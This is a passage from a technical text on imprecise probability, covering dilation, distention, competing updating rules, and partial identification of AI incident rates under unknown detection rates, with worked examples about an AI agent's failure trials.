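Many statistical observations, such as a run of trials, are informative about the unknown quantity under every prior. Wasserman and Seidenfeld find that this limits dilation. They use priors that fix only the probabilities of certain intervals, as in conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose an assessor gives probability 1/3 to each third of the range of failure rates, and then runs one trial. Whether or not the trial fails, the probability that the rate lies in the middle third then ranges from 0.2 to 0.5, so it dilates. The probability of the top third does not dilate, since it ranges from 0.4 to 0.75 after a failure and from 0 to 0.25 after a success. With ten equal intervals, only the middle two dilate. An interval of failure rates cannot dilate if some possible result is more likely at every rate inside it than at any rate outside it.

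Large samples can cause a related problem in contamination neighbourhoods, which Wasserman and Seidenfeld trace to a 1991 result by Luis Pericchi and Walley. Suppose an analyst measures a quantity repeatedly, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The base prior is normal with standard deviation 1, contamination is 10%, and the sample average equals the prior mean. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. The lower posterior probability that this interval contains the quantity is 0.91 after 10 measurements, 0.82 after 100 and only 0.36 after 10,000, while the upper probability stays above 0.95.

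The worst contaminating prior puts all its probability just outside the interval. As the sample grows, this prior predicts the data far better than the base prior, because it is concentrated close to the average while the base prior is spread over a wide range. This isn't dilation of a fixed event, because the interval depends on the data. The analyst can prevent the decline in lower probability by using a longer interval, with a multiplier that grows like the square root of the logarithm of the sample size. At 10,000 measurements, the multiplier would be about 3.03 instead of 1.96, and the lower probability would return to 0.90. The estimate still becomes more precise as data accumulate, though more slowly than the usual formula suggests.

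### Widening that is not dilation

The AI agent's trials show two kinds of widening that are not dilation. One follows a surprising result, such as four failures in 20 trials, so the developer could not have predicted it.

The other appears after a single trial, which widens the experts' interval of 0.01 to 0.05 whatever happens:

| Result of one trial | Range for the failure rate | Width |
|---|---|---|
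| None yet | 0.0100 to 0.0500 | 0.0400 |
| No failure | 0.0091 to 0.0495 | 0.0404 |
| Failure | 0.0198 to 0.1364 | 0.1166 |

Here the developer does know in advance that the interval will be wider. But a clean trial lowers both ends and a failure raises both, so neither new interval contains the old one and there is no dilation. The independence theorem explains why. Under every beta prior, one failure makes the next more likely. The trials would be independent only under a prior of unlimited strength, and no prior in the set has a strength above 100.

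The interval can also widen after every result when the set does contain an independent distribution. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, construct an event with an interval of 0.25 to 0.63. It becomes 0.27 to 0.83 after one result and 0.06 to 0.92 after the other, but the first result does not dilate it because the lower end rises from 0.25 to 0.27. They use the example to refute Pedersen and Wheeler's proposed general test for dilation. The test requires the event to be negatively associated with the result under the distributions closest to the lowest conditional probability, and positively associated under those closest to the highest. Every case of dilation passes this test, but so does Nielsen and Stewart's example. Wasserman and Seidenfeld had already found an exact condition for dilation when the observation has only two possible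 results.

### Distention

Stewart and Nielsen introduced *distention*, which concerns the whole set of distributions, whereas dilation concerns one event at a time. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The set's diameter is the largest distance between any two of its members, and an observation distends the set if every possible result increases the diameter.

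Neither dilation nor an increase in diameter implies the other. In the matching example, the two distributions differ by 0.8 over event G before the coin lands. Afterwards they differ by 0.8 over both G and the match, so the diameter has not changed even though the match has dilated. In another of Stewart and Nielsen's examples, the diameter rises from 0.100 to 0.167 after one result and to 0.107 after the other, yet neither result dilates any event.

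Dilation is commonly called the opposite of Bayesians' tendency to agree in the long run, but Stewart and Nielsen seem right that distention is the closer opposite. The theorem behind that tendency, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, measures disagreement by the largest difference in probability over all events, and by that measure the coin in the matching example does not increase disagreement. Distention also raises a practical worry for a committee whose members each hold a different distribution, since a devious experimenter could choose an observation that is certain to increase their disagreement.

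### Constriction

The reverse of dilation is *constriction*, in which every possible result of an observation narrows an event's probability interval to one inside the original. In *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023) prove that generalized Bayes' rule cannot produce constriction when the observation has finitely many possible results, or when the interval includes its endpoints.

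If the interval includes its endpoints, some distribution in the set gives the event its highest probability. Under that distribution, the probabilities after the possible results must average to the original one, so they cannot all be lower. At least one result therefore raises the upper end or leaves it unchanged, and the same argument applies to the lower end. In the remaining case, where the interval excludes its endpoints and there are infinitely many results, Caprio and Seidenfeld construct an exception in which every result turns an interval of 0.4 to 0.6 into a single number inside it. But developers' observations have finitely many possible results, so no test can be guaranteed to narrow an interval in this sense, although some tests are guaranteed to widen it.

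Other updating rules can avoid dilation, but they have other problems. Gong and Meng discuss the puzzle of three prisoners, A, B and C, one of whom has been chosen at random for parole while the other two will be executed. A asks the guard to name one of the other prisoners who will be executed. If A is the one to be paroled, the guard may name either B or C, and nobody knows which the guard prefers. Under generalized Bayes' rule, A's chance of parole dilates from 1/3 to an interval of 0 to 1/2, whichever name the guard gives. Dempster's rule, the updating method of Dempster-Shafer theory, gives exactly 1/2 in both cases, so A knows before asking that the probability will rise from 1/3 to 1/2. Anyone who bets at those prices will sell a bet on A's parole at 1/3 and buy it back at 1/2, for a certain loss.

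## Is dilation a defect?

Critics of imprecise probability see dilation as a sign that something is wrong with either sets of distributions or generalized Bayes' rule. They object that a seemingly uninformative observation can make a precise belief vague, and that a person who expects dilation may pay to avoid free evidence.

### White's coin game

The philosopher Roger White published the best-known version of the first complaint in 2010. A player has no evidence at all about some proposition p. A friend who knows whether p is true takes a fair coin, paints over both faces, and writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, with the true one on the heads side. The friend tosses the coin and it lands with "p" showing. If p is true, the coin has landed heads, and if p is false, it has landed tails. White's argument concerns five claims:

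1. Before the toss, the player's probability for p ranges from 0 to 1.
2. Before the toss, the player's probability for heads is exactly 1/2.
3. After seeing "p", the player knows that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true, so heads and p must have the same probability.
4. Seeing "p" is no evidence about p, so the probability of p does not change.
5. Seeing "p" is no evidence about heads, so the probability of heads does not change.

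These claims cannot all be true, since the last two leave the probability of p at 0 to 1 and the probability of heads at 1/2, while the third makes them equal. White rejects the first claim and holds that a person with no evidence either way should give p a probability of exactly 1/2. Under generalized Bayes' rule, the fifth claim is false instead, because the probability of heads dilates from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same dilation would occur if the coin had shown "not p".

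James Joyce, who defends sets of priors, also rejects the fifth claim. Pedersen and Wheeler quote his distinction between two ways one event can be uninformative about another. The events may be independent, or they may interact in an unknown way. Joyce puts the coin game in the second group because the writing on the coin bears strongly on whether it landed heads, but the player cannot tell in which direction.

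Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum reply that the result would be surprising even without imprecision, because the player learns an "if and only if" statement. Suppose the player's probability for p is exactly 0.9. The probability that p is true and the coin lands heads is then 0.45, and the probability that "p" shows is 0.5, so seeing "p" raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9. Seeing "not p" would lower it to 0.1. The probability of heads stays at 0.5 only if the probability of p started at 0.5. This considerably weakens White's argument, because only someone who already accepts White's answer to the first claim can rely on the fifth.

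A related objection uses the reflection principle, which holds that people who know what they will believe after learning something should already believe it. The player knows that heads will have a range of 0 to 1 whichever side shows, so the principle seems to require adopting that range before the toss, even though the coin is known to be fair. It does not require this if we apply it to each distribution separately. The distribution that gives heads 0.9 after "p" gives it 0.1 after "not p", and these average to 1/2. The two ranges look identical only because they omit which distribution supplies which value.

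### A compromise between White and Joyce

Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce are each half right. They use a version of the game with two coins, one fair and one of unknown bias, in which someone announces whether the two tosses match. The tosses are independent of each other, but the fair toss may still depend on the announcement. If the second coin lands heads with probability β, the fair coin's probability of heads after "match" is also β. So unless β is 1/2, the fair toss is not independent of the announcement, and the example seems paradoxical only if we assume that it is.

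Pedersen and Wheeler argue, however, that a person may still treat the announcement as irrelevant and keep a probability of 1/2 for the fair coin. With sets of distributions, one event can leave the probability range of another unchanged even though the two are not independent. They support their argument with a betting game in which, whenever the coins match, the player guesses whether both are heads or both are tails, winning one euro if right and losing one if wrong. A player who guesses by flipping another fair coin breaks even on average, whatever β is.

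Their diagnosis of the missing independence is convincing, but their compromise is less so. After "match", both coins have landed heads or neither has. Someone who keeps 1/2 for the fair coin must therefore either give the mystery coin 1/2 as well, which is White's conclusion, or give different probabilities to two events that are certain to agree. The betting game also shows only that random guessing is safe. A player whose probability for heads was really 1/2 would be willing to guess heads every time, and an opponent who knew this could choose a low β and win steadily.

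Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two possible ways to avoid dilation, by changing the updating rule or by allowing only sets of distributions that cannot dilate. The second would exclude almost all imprecise belief about a world that contains coins, because suitable coins can make any imprecise set dilate some event.

### Paying to avoid free evidence

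I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of someone with a single prior. Stewart and Nielsen state the theorem by comparing the value of deciding now with the value of waiting for the evidence. The value of deciding now is the expected utility of the best option. The value of waiting is the average, over the possible results, of the expected utility of the best option given each result. Waiting can't have a lower value, because the person could always ignore the result and choose the same option they would have chosen now.

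This can fail for a set of priors, as in the previous section's example of a warning flag whose meaning is unknown. The evaluator's probability of harm starts at exactly 0.1 and widens to between 0 and 0.2 whether or not the flag appears. Suppose that releasing a harmless system gains 10 units, releasing a harmful one loses 50, and holding a system back gains nothing. Without the test, release has an expected gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the evaluator releases the system.

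After the test, the probability of harm could be as high as 0.2, which would give release an expected gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. An evaluator who picks the option with the best worst case will therefore hold the system back whatever the test shows, and gain nothing. An evaluator who foresees this would pay up to 4 units not to see a free test result. Joseph Kadane and colleagues call such a payment "negative tuition".

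Yet the test never harms someone who acts on a single distribution from the set. If all harmful systems receive a flag, the evaluator should hold back flagged systems and release the others, for an expected gain of 5. If no harmful systems receive a flag, the reverse policy also gains 5. If half of them do, the test is worthless and the gain stays at 4. The loss occurs because the evaluator guards against a different distribution after each result. After a flag, the evaluator worries that all harmful systems are flagged, and after no flag, that none of them are.

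One reply is that the evaluator should choose a complete plan before the test and judge it as a whole:

| Plan | Expected gain across the set |
|---|---|
| Release whatever the test shows | 4 |
| Release only if there is no flag | −1 to 5 |
| Release only if there is a flag | −1 to 5 |
| Never release | 0 |

The plan with the best worst case is to release the system whatever the test shows, so the free test does no harm if the cautious evaluator keeps to that plan. But once a flag appears, the worst case for release is −2, and the same evaluator will want to hold the system back. With a single prior, a plan that is best in advance is still best when the time comes to act. Pedersen and Wheeler point out that this no longer holds for sets of priors, and they think one well-known argument against imprecise probability overlooks this.

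Another reply is that the fault lies in the decision rule. Levi's rule permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set, so the evaluator may still release the system after either result. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to give anything up to avoid learning the result, but the rule also permits holding the system back and losing the 4 units.

Gong and Meng argue that dilation is more or less troubling depending on what the interval means. If the interval estimates a true probability, an observation that is certain to widen it defeats the purpose of collecting data. If its ends are betting prices, a wider interval only makes a person decline more bets, and nobody can exploit that for a certain profit. This is a good defence for a gambler, who can decline to bet, but the evaluator has to release the system or hold it back, and either choice can have bad consequences.

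### Dempster's rule and the geometric rule

Let A be the event of interest and B the observation. Under generalized Bayes' rule, the bounds are the lowest and highest values of P(A and B)/P(B) across the set. Two other rules calculate the numerator and denominator separately:

- Dempster's rule: upper P(A | B) = upper P(A and B) / upper P(B)
- Geometric rule: lower P(A | B) = lower P(A and B) / lower P(B)

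The other bound is 1 minus the corresponding bound for "not A". Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed the geometric rule in 1977 as an alternative to Dempster's. Both rules were meant for Dempster-Shafer theory, but the formulas can be applied to other sets.

If every distribution in the set gives B the same probability, the denominators are equal and all three rules agree. The warning flag has probability exactly 0.5, and so does seeing "p" in White's game. Switching to either alternative rule would therefore not change the dilation in either case.

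The rules give different answers when the probability of the observation is imprecise. Gong and Meng illustrate this with an invented poll, set before the 2016 American election, that asked voters whether they supported Clinton or Trump and whether they were Democrats or Republicans. Of the voters, 40% answered both questions, 20% named only a candidate, 20% named only a party, and 20% answered neither. Each group was evenly divided in the answers it gave. Clinton's support is therefore between 30% and 70%.

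The rules for estimating Clinton's support among Democrats treat voters who did not name a party differently. Under the geometric rule, the pollster keeps only those who said they were Democrats. Under Dempster's rule, the pollster also keeps everyone who named no party, as if they were all Democrats. Under generalized Bayes' rule, the pollster considers every possible way of dividing the voters who named no party between the two parties. At one extreme, all the Clinton supporters among them are Democrats and all the Trump supporters are Republicans.

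Gong and Meng also apply the rules to the puzzle of the three prisoners, in which the guard names one of the other two who will be executed. The answers are the same whichever party the voter belongs to and whichever prisoner the guard names:

| | Clinton's support | A's chance of parole |
|---|---|---|
| Before the observation | 0.30 to 0.70 | 1/3 |
| Generalized Bayes' rule | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0 to 1/2 |
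| Dempster's rule | 0.29 to 0.71 | 1/2 |
| Geometric rule | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0 |

In the poll, the geometric rule narrows the range whatever the voter's party. This effect, called constriction, is hard to justify, because if every possible answer would rule out 31% support, the pollster could have ruled it out without asking.

In the prisoner example, the geometric rule leads to a sure loss, as Dempster's rule does, but in the other direction. Prisoner A would pay 1/3 for a ticket worth 1 if A receives parole, and then consider the ticket worthless whatever the guard said. Dempster's rule gives 1/2 whether the guard says "B" or "C". The first answer is correct only if the guard would always name B when free to choose, and the second only if the guard would always name C, so they can't both be correct for the same guard.

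Generalized Bayes' rule avoids sure loss and constriction in both examples, but its intervals always contain those of Dempster's rule and the geometric rule, so it dilates at least as often as either. Gong and Meng call this a form of overfitting, because each end of the interval is calculated for a guard whose habits suit the particular answer given. They also prove that, for an observation with two possible results, if either Dempster's rule or the geometric rule dilates an event, the other constricts it.

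Dempster's rule has one clear advantage over the other two rules. It can narrow an event's probability range when that range is 0 to 1 and the observation has a lower probability above zero, and they can't. (The near-ignorance models avoid this restriction because they give the observations themselves a lower probability of zero.) In an example that Gong and Meng take from the statistician Andrew Gelman, a boxer is about to fight a wrestler and nobody knows anything about their chances. A witness reports that the boxer won if and only if a fair coin landed heads. Dempster's rule gives the boxer a probability of 1/2, while generalized Bayes' rule leaves it at 0 to 1. Gong and Meng think that 1/2 is reasonable if the coin somehow decided the fight, but that the wide range is right if the witness merely happened to see both results.

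The choice of rule partly depends on how the information arose, which may not be clear from the data alone. Generalized Bayes' rule seems the best default, since an unnecessarily wide interval is usually easier to correct than a precise number based on impossible assumptions. A dilated interval can also be enough for a decision. If the guard names B and then offers to let A swap fates with C, A should accept, because A's chance of parole is at most 1/2 and C's is at least 1/2.

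### Ignoring the observation or averaging over the set

Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern argued in 2004 that a person with a set of distributions is sometimes better off ignoring evidence, even when it is relevant. Pedersen and Wheeler describe Grünwald and Halpern's proposal as a test of whether updating a particular hypothesis on a particular observation is beneficial in expectation. They object that the test requires probabilities about probabilities, which are hard to interpret. The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, which meant departing from Bayes' rule.

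If the evaluator ignores the flag, they release the system whatever the test shows. This guarantees an expected gain of 4 and gives up at most the 1 extra unit that an informative flag could have added. Ignoring the flag is a good choice while nobody knows what it means, but not once there is evidence that it means danger. The evaluator should make this choice before running the test, since deciding to ignore a flag after it appears will look like an excuse.

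Hibshman and Weninger try to reduce dilation with their higher-order sets. In their model, the original distributions determine whether two events are independent, and the higher levels determine whether an observation should change someone's confidence. They recommend a uniform distribution over the original set, which would make every possible link between harm and the flag equally credible. The average probability of harm is then 0.1 with or without a flag, and the dilation disappears.

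Averaging in the same way in White's game gives p a probability of 1/2 and leaves heads at 1/2 after the toss, so a defender of imprecise belief who does this has accepted White's answer. The evaluator would also be assuming a symmetry between "flags mean danger" and "flags mean safety". There is no evidence for that symmetry, and most people who build warning systems would reject it.

### When an interval dilates

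Dilation requires a model that leaves open how the observation and the event are related. An analyst who sees an interval dilate should therefore first check whether the model has left out something already known. If a random number generator produced the flags, they are independent of harm, and a set of priors that allows any other relation is wrong. Pedersen and Wheeler call the resulting dilation "improper." Correcting the set returns the probability of harm to exactly 0.1.

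If nothing is known about the relation, the wide interval is an accurate warning. Testing more systems will not narrow it, because a count of flags contains no information about which systems were harmful. To narrow it, the analyst needs outcomes for both flagged and unflagged systems. Until then, it is sensible to report the original 0.1 beside the range of 0 to 0.2 and explain that the difference comes from not knowing how flags relate to harm.

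Ending the dilation may not be enough to make the test useful. If a validation study shows that the test flags at least 60% of harmful systems, the probability of harm is 0.12 to 0.20 with a flag and 0 to 0.08 without one. The cautious evaluator now holds back flagged systems and releases the rest, for an expected gain of between 2.6 and 5. The worst case is below the 4 units available without the test, so this evaluator would still give up as much as 1.4 units to avoid seeing the result. The test would be worth having under every distribution in the set only if the study showed that it flags at least five in six harmful systems.

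## Sets of likelihoods when reporting and detection rates are unknown

In the AI agent examples so far, the developer has recorded every failure. In public use, nobody watches every task, so some harmful incidents go unnoticed, and people who notice one may not report it. The *detection rate* is the chance that an incident is recorded. When nobody knows this rate, analysts with the same prior can still reach very different conclusions because they may disagree about the likelihood.

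Suppose incidents follow a Poisson process, which means that they occur independently at a steady average rate of λ a year. If each one enters the record with probability d, independently of the others, then recorded incidents also follow a Poisson process, with rate dλ. The likelihood of k reports in T years is proportional to

(dλT)ᵏ × exp(−dλT).

The likelihood depends on the detection rate d and the incident rate λ only through their product. Three incidents a year with a detection rate of 0.1 and 0.375 incidents a year with a detection rate of 0.8 both produce 0.3 reports a year, and no record of reports, however long, can distinguish them. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) describes the same ambiguity in statistical models of counts, where a high count may come from a high underlying rate or a high reporting rate. The timing of reports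 seldom helps. For infectious diseases, *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) finds that models with different reporting probabilities can fit a series of case counts almost equally well.

### Updating priors and likelihoods together

A *set of likelihoods* contains several candidate models of how the true events produce the recorded data. The analyst applies generalized Bayes' rule to every pairing of a prior with a likelihood. In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) build a model of this kind for economic decisions and credit Peter Huber and Peter Walley with earlier versions.

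The usual prior for a Poisson rate is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, called shape and rate. A gamma prior with shape 2 and rate 1 has a mean of 2 incidents a year and counts for as much as having seen 2 incidents in one fully observed year. For a given detection rate d, the posterior is also a gamma distribution, and

posterior mean = (2 + k) / (1 + dT).

Suppose the analyst knows only that the detection rate d lies between 0.1 and 0.8. After three reports in 10 years, the posterior mean is 5/9 ≈ 0.56 if d is 0.8 and 5/2 = 2.5 if d is 0.1. The first row of the table shows what happens if reports keep arriving at the same rate. The second row fixes d at 0.3 and varies the prior mean from 1 to 4 incidents a year by changing the shape parameter. The third row varies both d and the prior mean.

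| | 3 reports in 10 years | 30 in 100 years | 300 in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prior, detection rate 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.56 to 2.50 | 0.40 to 2.91 | 0.38 to 2.99 |
| Several priors, detection rate 0.3 | 1.00 to 1.75 | 1.00 to 1.10 | 1.00 to 1.01 |
| Several priors, detection rate 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.44 to 3.50 | 0.38 to 3.09 | 0.38 to 3.01 |

The disagreement between priors soon disappears with more data, but the disagreement about detection remains. In the first row, the imprecision grows from 1.94 to 2.61. As the record lengthens, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower rises from 4.5 to 7.9 and approaches a limit of 8, which is 0.8/0.1.

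The range widens because the prior loses influence as the record grows. At a detection rate of 0.1, 10 years of records carry only as much information as one year of complete observation, which is also the weight of the prior, so the prior lowers the estimate from 3 to 2.5. At 0.8, it raises the estimate from 0.375 to 0.56. Both estimates start close to the prior mean of 2 and move apart as records accumulate. If the analyst had put the prior on the rate of reports instead of the rate of incidents, the ratio of the bounds would have been 8 from the start.

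Three reports turn an exact prior mean of 2 into a range that extends above and below 2. This is not dilation, because with no reports in 10 years the range would be 0.22 to 1, entirely below 2.

The first row would also be the same if the detection rate changed from year to year within its limits, because only its average over the whole period affects the posterior. Predicting next year's reports is harder if detection keeps changing. Epstein and Schneider illustrate this with a series of urns, each holding five black or white balls. One ball has the same colour in every urn. For each urn, a new administrator chooses the other four, including at least one of each colour. Even someone who knows that the constant ball is black can say only that the next draw has a chance of between 2/5 and 4/5 of being black. More draws will not narrow that range, because they give no information about what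 the next administrator will choose.

### Putting a prior on the detection rate

A Bayesian would usually give the detection rate a prior too. If that prior is uniform from 0.1 to 0.8, the posterior mean is 1.27 incidents a year after three reports in 10 years, and 1.17 after 300 reports in 1,000 years. Even after 1,000 years, the full posterior still shows a lot of uncertainty, with a 95% credible interval from about 0.4 to 2.7.

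The mean and shape of that posterior still depend on the prior for the detection rate. With a prior density proportional to 1/d, which favours low detection rates, the posterior mean after 1,000 years is about 1.5. With a density proportional to d, it is about 0.9. Two analysts with these priors could continue to disagree however much data they shared.

The single posterior can also give a false impression of learning. Under the uniform prior, the expected detection rate starts at 0.45 and falls to about 0.35 after the long record. The reports alone are equally compatible with every detection rate, so the fall comes from the prior for incidents. That prior has a mean of about two incidents a year, which makes low detection a more likely explanation for so few reports.

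Economists face the same difficulty in models where data determine some combinations of the unknowns but not the unknowns themselves. *Robust Bayesian* methods by Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa keep a single prior for what the data can determine, here the rate of reports, and allow every possible prior for the rest, here how that rate divides into incidents and detection. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) recommends this approach because the answer then does not depend on a belief that data can never revise.

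How much this matters varies from case to case. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) reports that in some economic applications, much of the apparent information in an ordinary posterior came from the part of the prior that data cannot revise. In the paper's analysis of oil supply shocks, however, the robust and ordinary intervals were similar. An analyst can calculate both to check whether the choice of prior is harmless.

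Discarding detection rates that fit the data badly would do little to narrow the range for the incident record. Under the gamma prior, the best-fitting detection rate in the long run is 0.15, and it makes the record only 5.6 times as probable as a rate of 0.8 does. This ratio stays the same as reports accumulate, and it too comes from the prior for incidents. Epstein and Schneider's updating rule involves similar discarding, and Heyen (2014) shows that the rule can lead a supposedly cautious person to prefer a bet on an urn of unknown composition to the same bet on a known one.

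### Partial identification

The economist Charles Manski developed a theory of *partial identification* for such problems. A quantity is partially identified if even unlimited data would narrow it only to a set of values. With 0.3 reports a year and a detection rate between 0.1 and 0.8, that set runs from 0.375 to 3 incidents a year. Manski reports the whole set, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows it.

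Manski and Francesca Molinari applied this approach early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when few people had been tested. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020), they point out that a lower bound is easy to obtain but a credible and informative upper bound is much harder. They assumed only weak relationships between infection rates in the tested and untested populations. Under these assumptions, the share of people infected by 6 April 2020 was between 0.1% and 51.7% in Illinois, between 0.8% and 64.5% in New York, and between 0.3% and 51.0% in Italy.

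These ranges are too wide to guide most decisions, but wide ranges can still rule out a misleading figure. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died. Manski and Molinari found that the fatality rate among everyone infected was between 0.1% and 8.6%, so the widely available 12.5% figure overstated that rate under every possibility they allowed.

The same asymmetry applies to AI incidents. If every report is genuine, there were at least as many incidents as reports. The long-run upper bound is inversely proportional to the lowest detection rate the analyst considers, so lowering that rate from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise it from 3 incidents a year to 30. The analyst should therefore justify the lowest detection rate more carefully than any other part of the model.

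### Evidence about detection

*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) explains that analysts must supply extra information to separate under-reporting from the true rate. One source is a subset of cases with a complete count. Suppose an auditor compiles a list of 20 incidents without using the database, perhaps from insurance claims, and finds six of them in it. A 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is then 0.12 to 0.54. At 0.3 reports a year, that implies 0.55 to 2.5 incidents a year. The ratio of the bounds falls from 8 to about 4.6, and no number of additional reports could narrow it this way. The 20 incidents must be typical, but incidents that lead to insurance claims may be unusually likely to reach the news.

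Repeated reports of the same incident can also help estimate the detection rate. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses duplicate reports from city residents. Once a first report shows that a problem exists, the rate of further reports indicates how readily people report it. If a problem receives an average of 0.5 reports while it lasts, the chance that nobody reports it is exp(−0.5) = 0.61, so the detection rate is 0.39. This works when residents report independently. It would probably overestimate detection for AI incidents, because journalists often follow up one another's stories.

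No audit has established a general detection rate for AI incidents, but there are good reasons to allow a wide range of values. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 362 incidents in 2025 in the AI Incident Database, whose editors review each submission. The OECD's automated monitor of news reports found an average of 326 a month over a six-month period. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives running totals of 1,460 for the database and 9,218 for the monitor, and describes under-reporting of AI harms as systemic. If the monitor's incidents were all genuine and distinct, the database could hold at most 16% of all incidents. But the two projects define incidents differently, so this comparison is only weak evidence of a low detection rate.

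Both collections rely heavily on news coverage. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), incident databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking companies. A range of 0.1 to 0.8 reasonably illustrates this uncertainty, but no one has measured either end.

Changes over time are also ambiguous. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, so the 2025 figure is 55% higher. A rise in the detection rate from 0.20 to 0.31 would produce the same increase even if the actual number of incidents had not changed.

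### When analysts can ignore missing data

Analysts often drop missing records and treat the remaining data as complete. Whether this is safe depends on why the records are missing. In *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, De Cooman and Zaffalon give the example of a perfectly accurate medical test for a disease that affects 1% of patients, where one patient's result is missing. Ignoring the missing result leaves the probability that this patient is healthy at 0.99, as before the test.

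Let a be the chance that a negative result goes missing and b the chance that a positive one does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the patient is healthy is

0.99a / (0.99a + 0.01b).

If a and b are equal, they cancel and the probability is 0.99. It is 0 if only positive results go missing and 1 if only negative ones do. An analyst who knows nothing about a and b can therefore say only that the probability lies between 0 and 1. If the analyst knows that neither kind of result is more than ten times as likely to go missing as the other, the range narrows to between 0.908 and 0.999.

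The general condition for ignoring why an observation is incomplete is *coarsening at random*. An incomplete observation leaves several possibilities, and the condition requires that each would have produced it with the same probability. That shared probability then cancels in Bayes' rule. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern argued that the condition rarely holds, and Utkin and Augustin (2005) agree in *Decision making under incomplete data using the imprecise Dirichlet model* that real data often violate it.

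AI incident records probably violate it too. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that harms such as growing emotional dependence rarely produce a single reportable event. Suppose a database contains 80 sudden harms and 20 gradual ones. If both kinds had the same detection rate, gradual harms would make up 20% of the true total, whatever that rate was. If each kind could have any detection rate from 0.1 to 0.8, their share could be from 3% to 67%. If we also assume that gradual harms are no easier to detect than sudden ones, the lower end rises to 20%.

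When nothing is known about why data are missing, De Cooman and Zaffalon recommend a *conservative updating rule*. The analyst fills in the missing values in every possible way, calculates the answer for each completed data set, and reports the lowest and highest answers. The rule assumes that once all the values are known, knowing that some were missing adds no information about the question of interest.

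Utkin and Augustin apply a similar idea to the imprecise Dirichlet model. Suppose the developer of the AI agent runs 20 trials but loses the logs of three, and the other 17 contain no failures. With s = 1, dropping the lost trials gives a probability of failure between 0 and 1/18 = 0.056. Allowing for up to three failures in the lost logs raises the upper end to (3 + 1)/21 = 0.19. The larger figure is the right one if failures sometimes crash the logging software.

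It would be too pessimistic if the developer knew that a routine disk fault had destroyed two of the logs. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) proposes ignoring missing values where coarsening at random is known to hold and considering every completion elsewhere. The developer would drop those two trials and allow for a failure in the third, which gives an upper end of 2/19 = 0.105.

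The possibility that an observation could have gone unreported can change a conclusion even when no data are missing. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a version of the three prisoners puzzle, a contestant hoping to find a car chooses one of three doors, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door is never worse on average, just as prisoner A never loses by swapping fates with C. De Cooman and Zaffalon show that this no longer holds if the host could have declined to open a door, because the chance that the car is behind the contestant's door then ranges from 0 to 1. It is 1, for example, if the host opens a door only when the contestant has chosen correctly.

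### When near-ignorance prevents learning

Imperfect records can make near-ignorance models uninformative even when the analyst knows the exact error rates. *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani, 2005) considers observations that may put an outcome in the wrong category. If every outcome has some chance of being mistaken for every other, even one in a million, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives the next outcome a probability range of 0 to 1 after any amount of data.

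The most extreme priors in the set prevent learning. Someone who is almost certain that every patient in a population is ill will treat each negative test as an error. Ten negative tests in a row make this explanation very implausible, but a prior with a mean even closer to 1 can still give a posterior mean near 1, and the set has no largest prior mean. If the test could never miss an illness, a single negative result would refute the belief that everyone is ill, and learning would be possible.

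In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) extend the result to any near-ignorance set of priors. The posterior range is the same as the prior range if two conditions hold. Before the data are seen, the set must give the quantity its full possible range. The likelihood must also be positive wherever the quantity reaches its highest or lowest possible value, and continuous nearby. According to the 2005 paper, putting a continuous prior on the error rate doesn't help, because it assigns zero probability to an error rate of exactly zero.

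Records that miss incidents but never invent them are a partial exception. A report rules out an incident rate of zero, so it raises the lower bound. Nothing lowers the upper bound, because any trial without a report might have had an undetected incident. For the AI agent, 20 trials without a failure gave an upper bound of 0.048 with s = 1. If the monitoring software misses one failure in a thousand, the upper bound returns to 1.

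That bound is hard to take seriously. The probability of failure stays near 1 only if the prior mean is within about 10⁻⁵⁸ of 1, because 20 consecutive misses have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. Capping the prior mean at 0.99 brings the upper bound back to about 0.047. Excluding extreme means did not cure belief inertia when prior strength was unlimited, but here the strength is fixed. Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that excluding such priors restores learning, but point out that the set then no longer expresses near-ignorance.

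They conclude that researchers should look for models of weak belief that are stronger than near-ignorance. This seems right for incident records, where some errors are certain to occur and a little prior knowledge is usually available. The experts' priors for the AI agent have means from 1% to 5%. With these priors, the posterior range hardly changes if the monitor misses one failure in a thousand.

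## Interval, evidence-theory and Bayesian answers to the Sandia challenge problems

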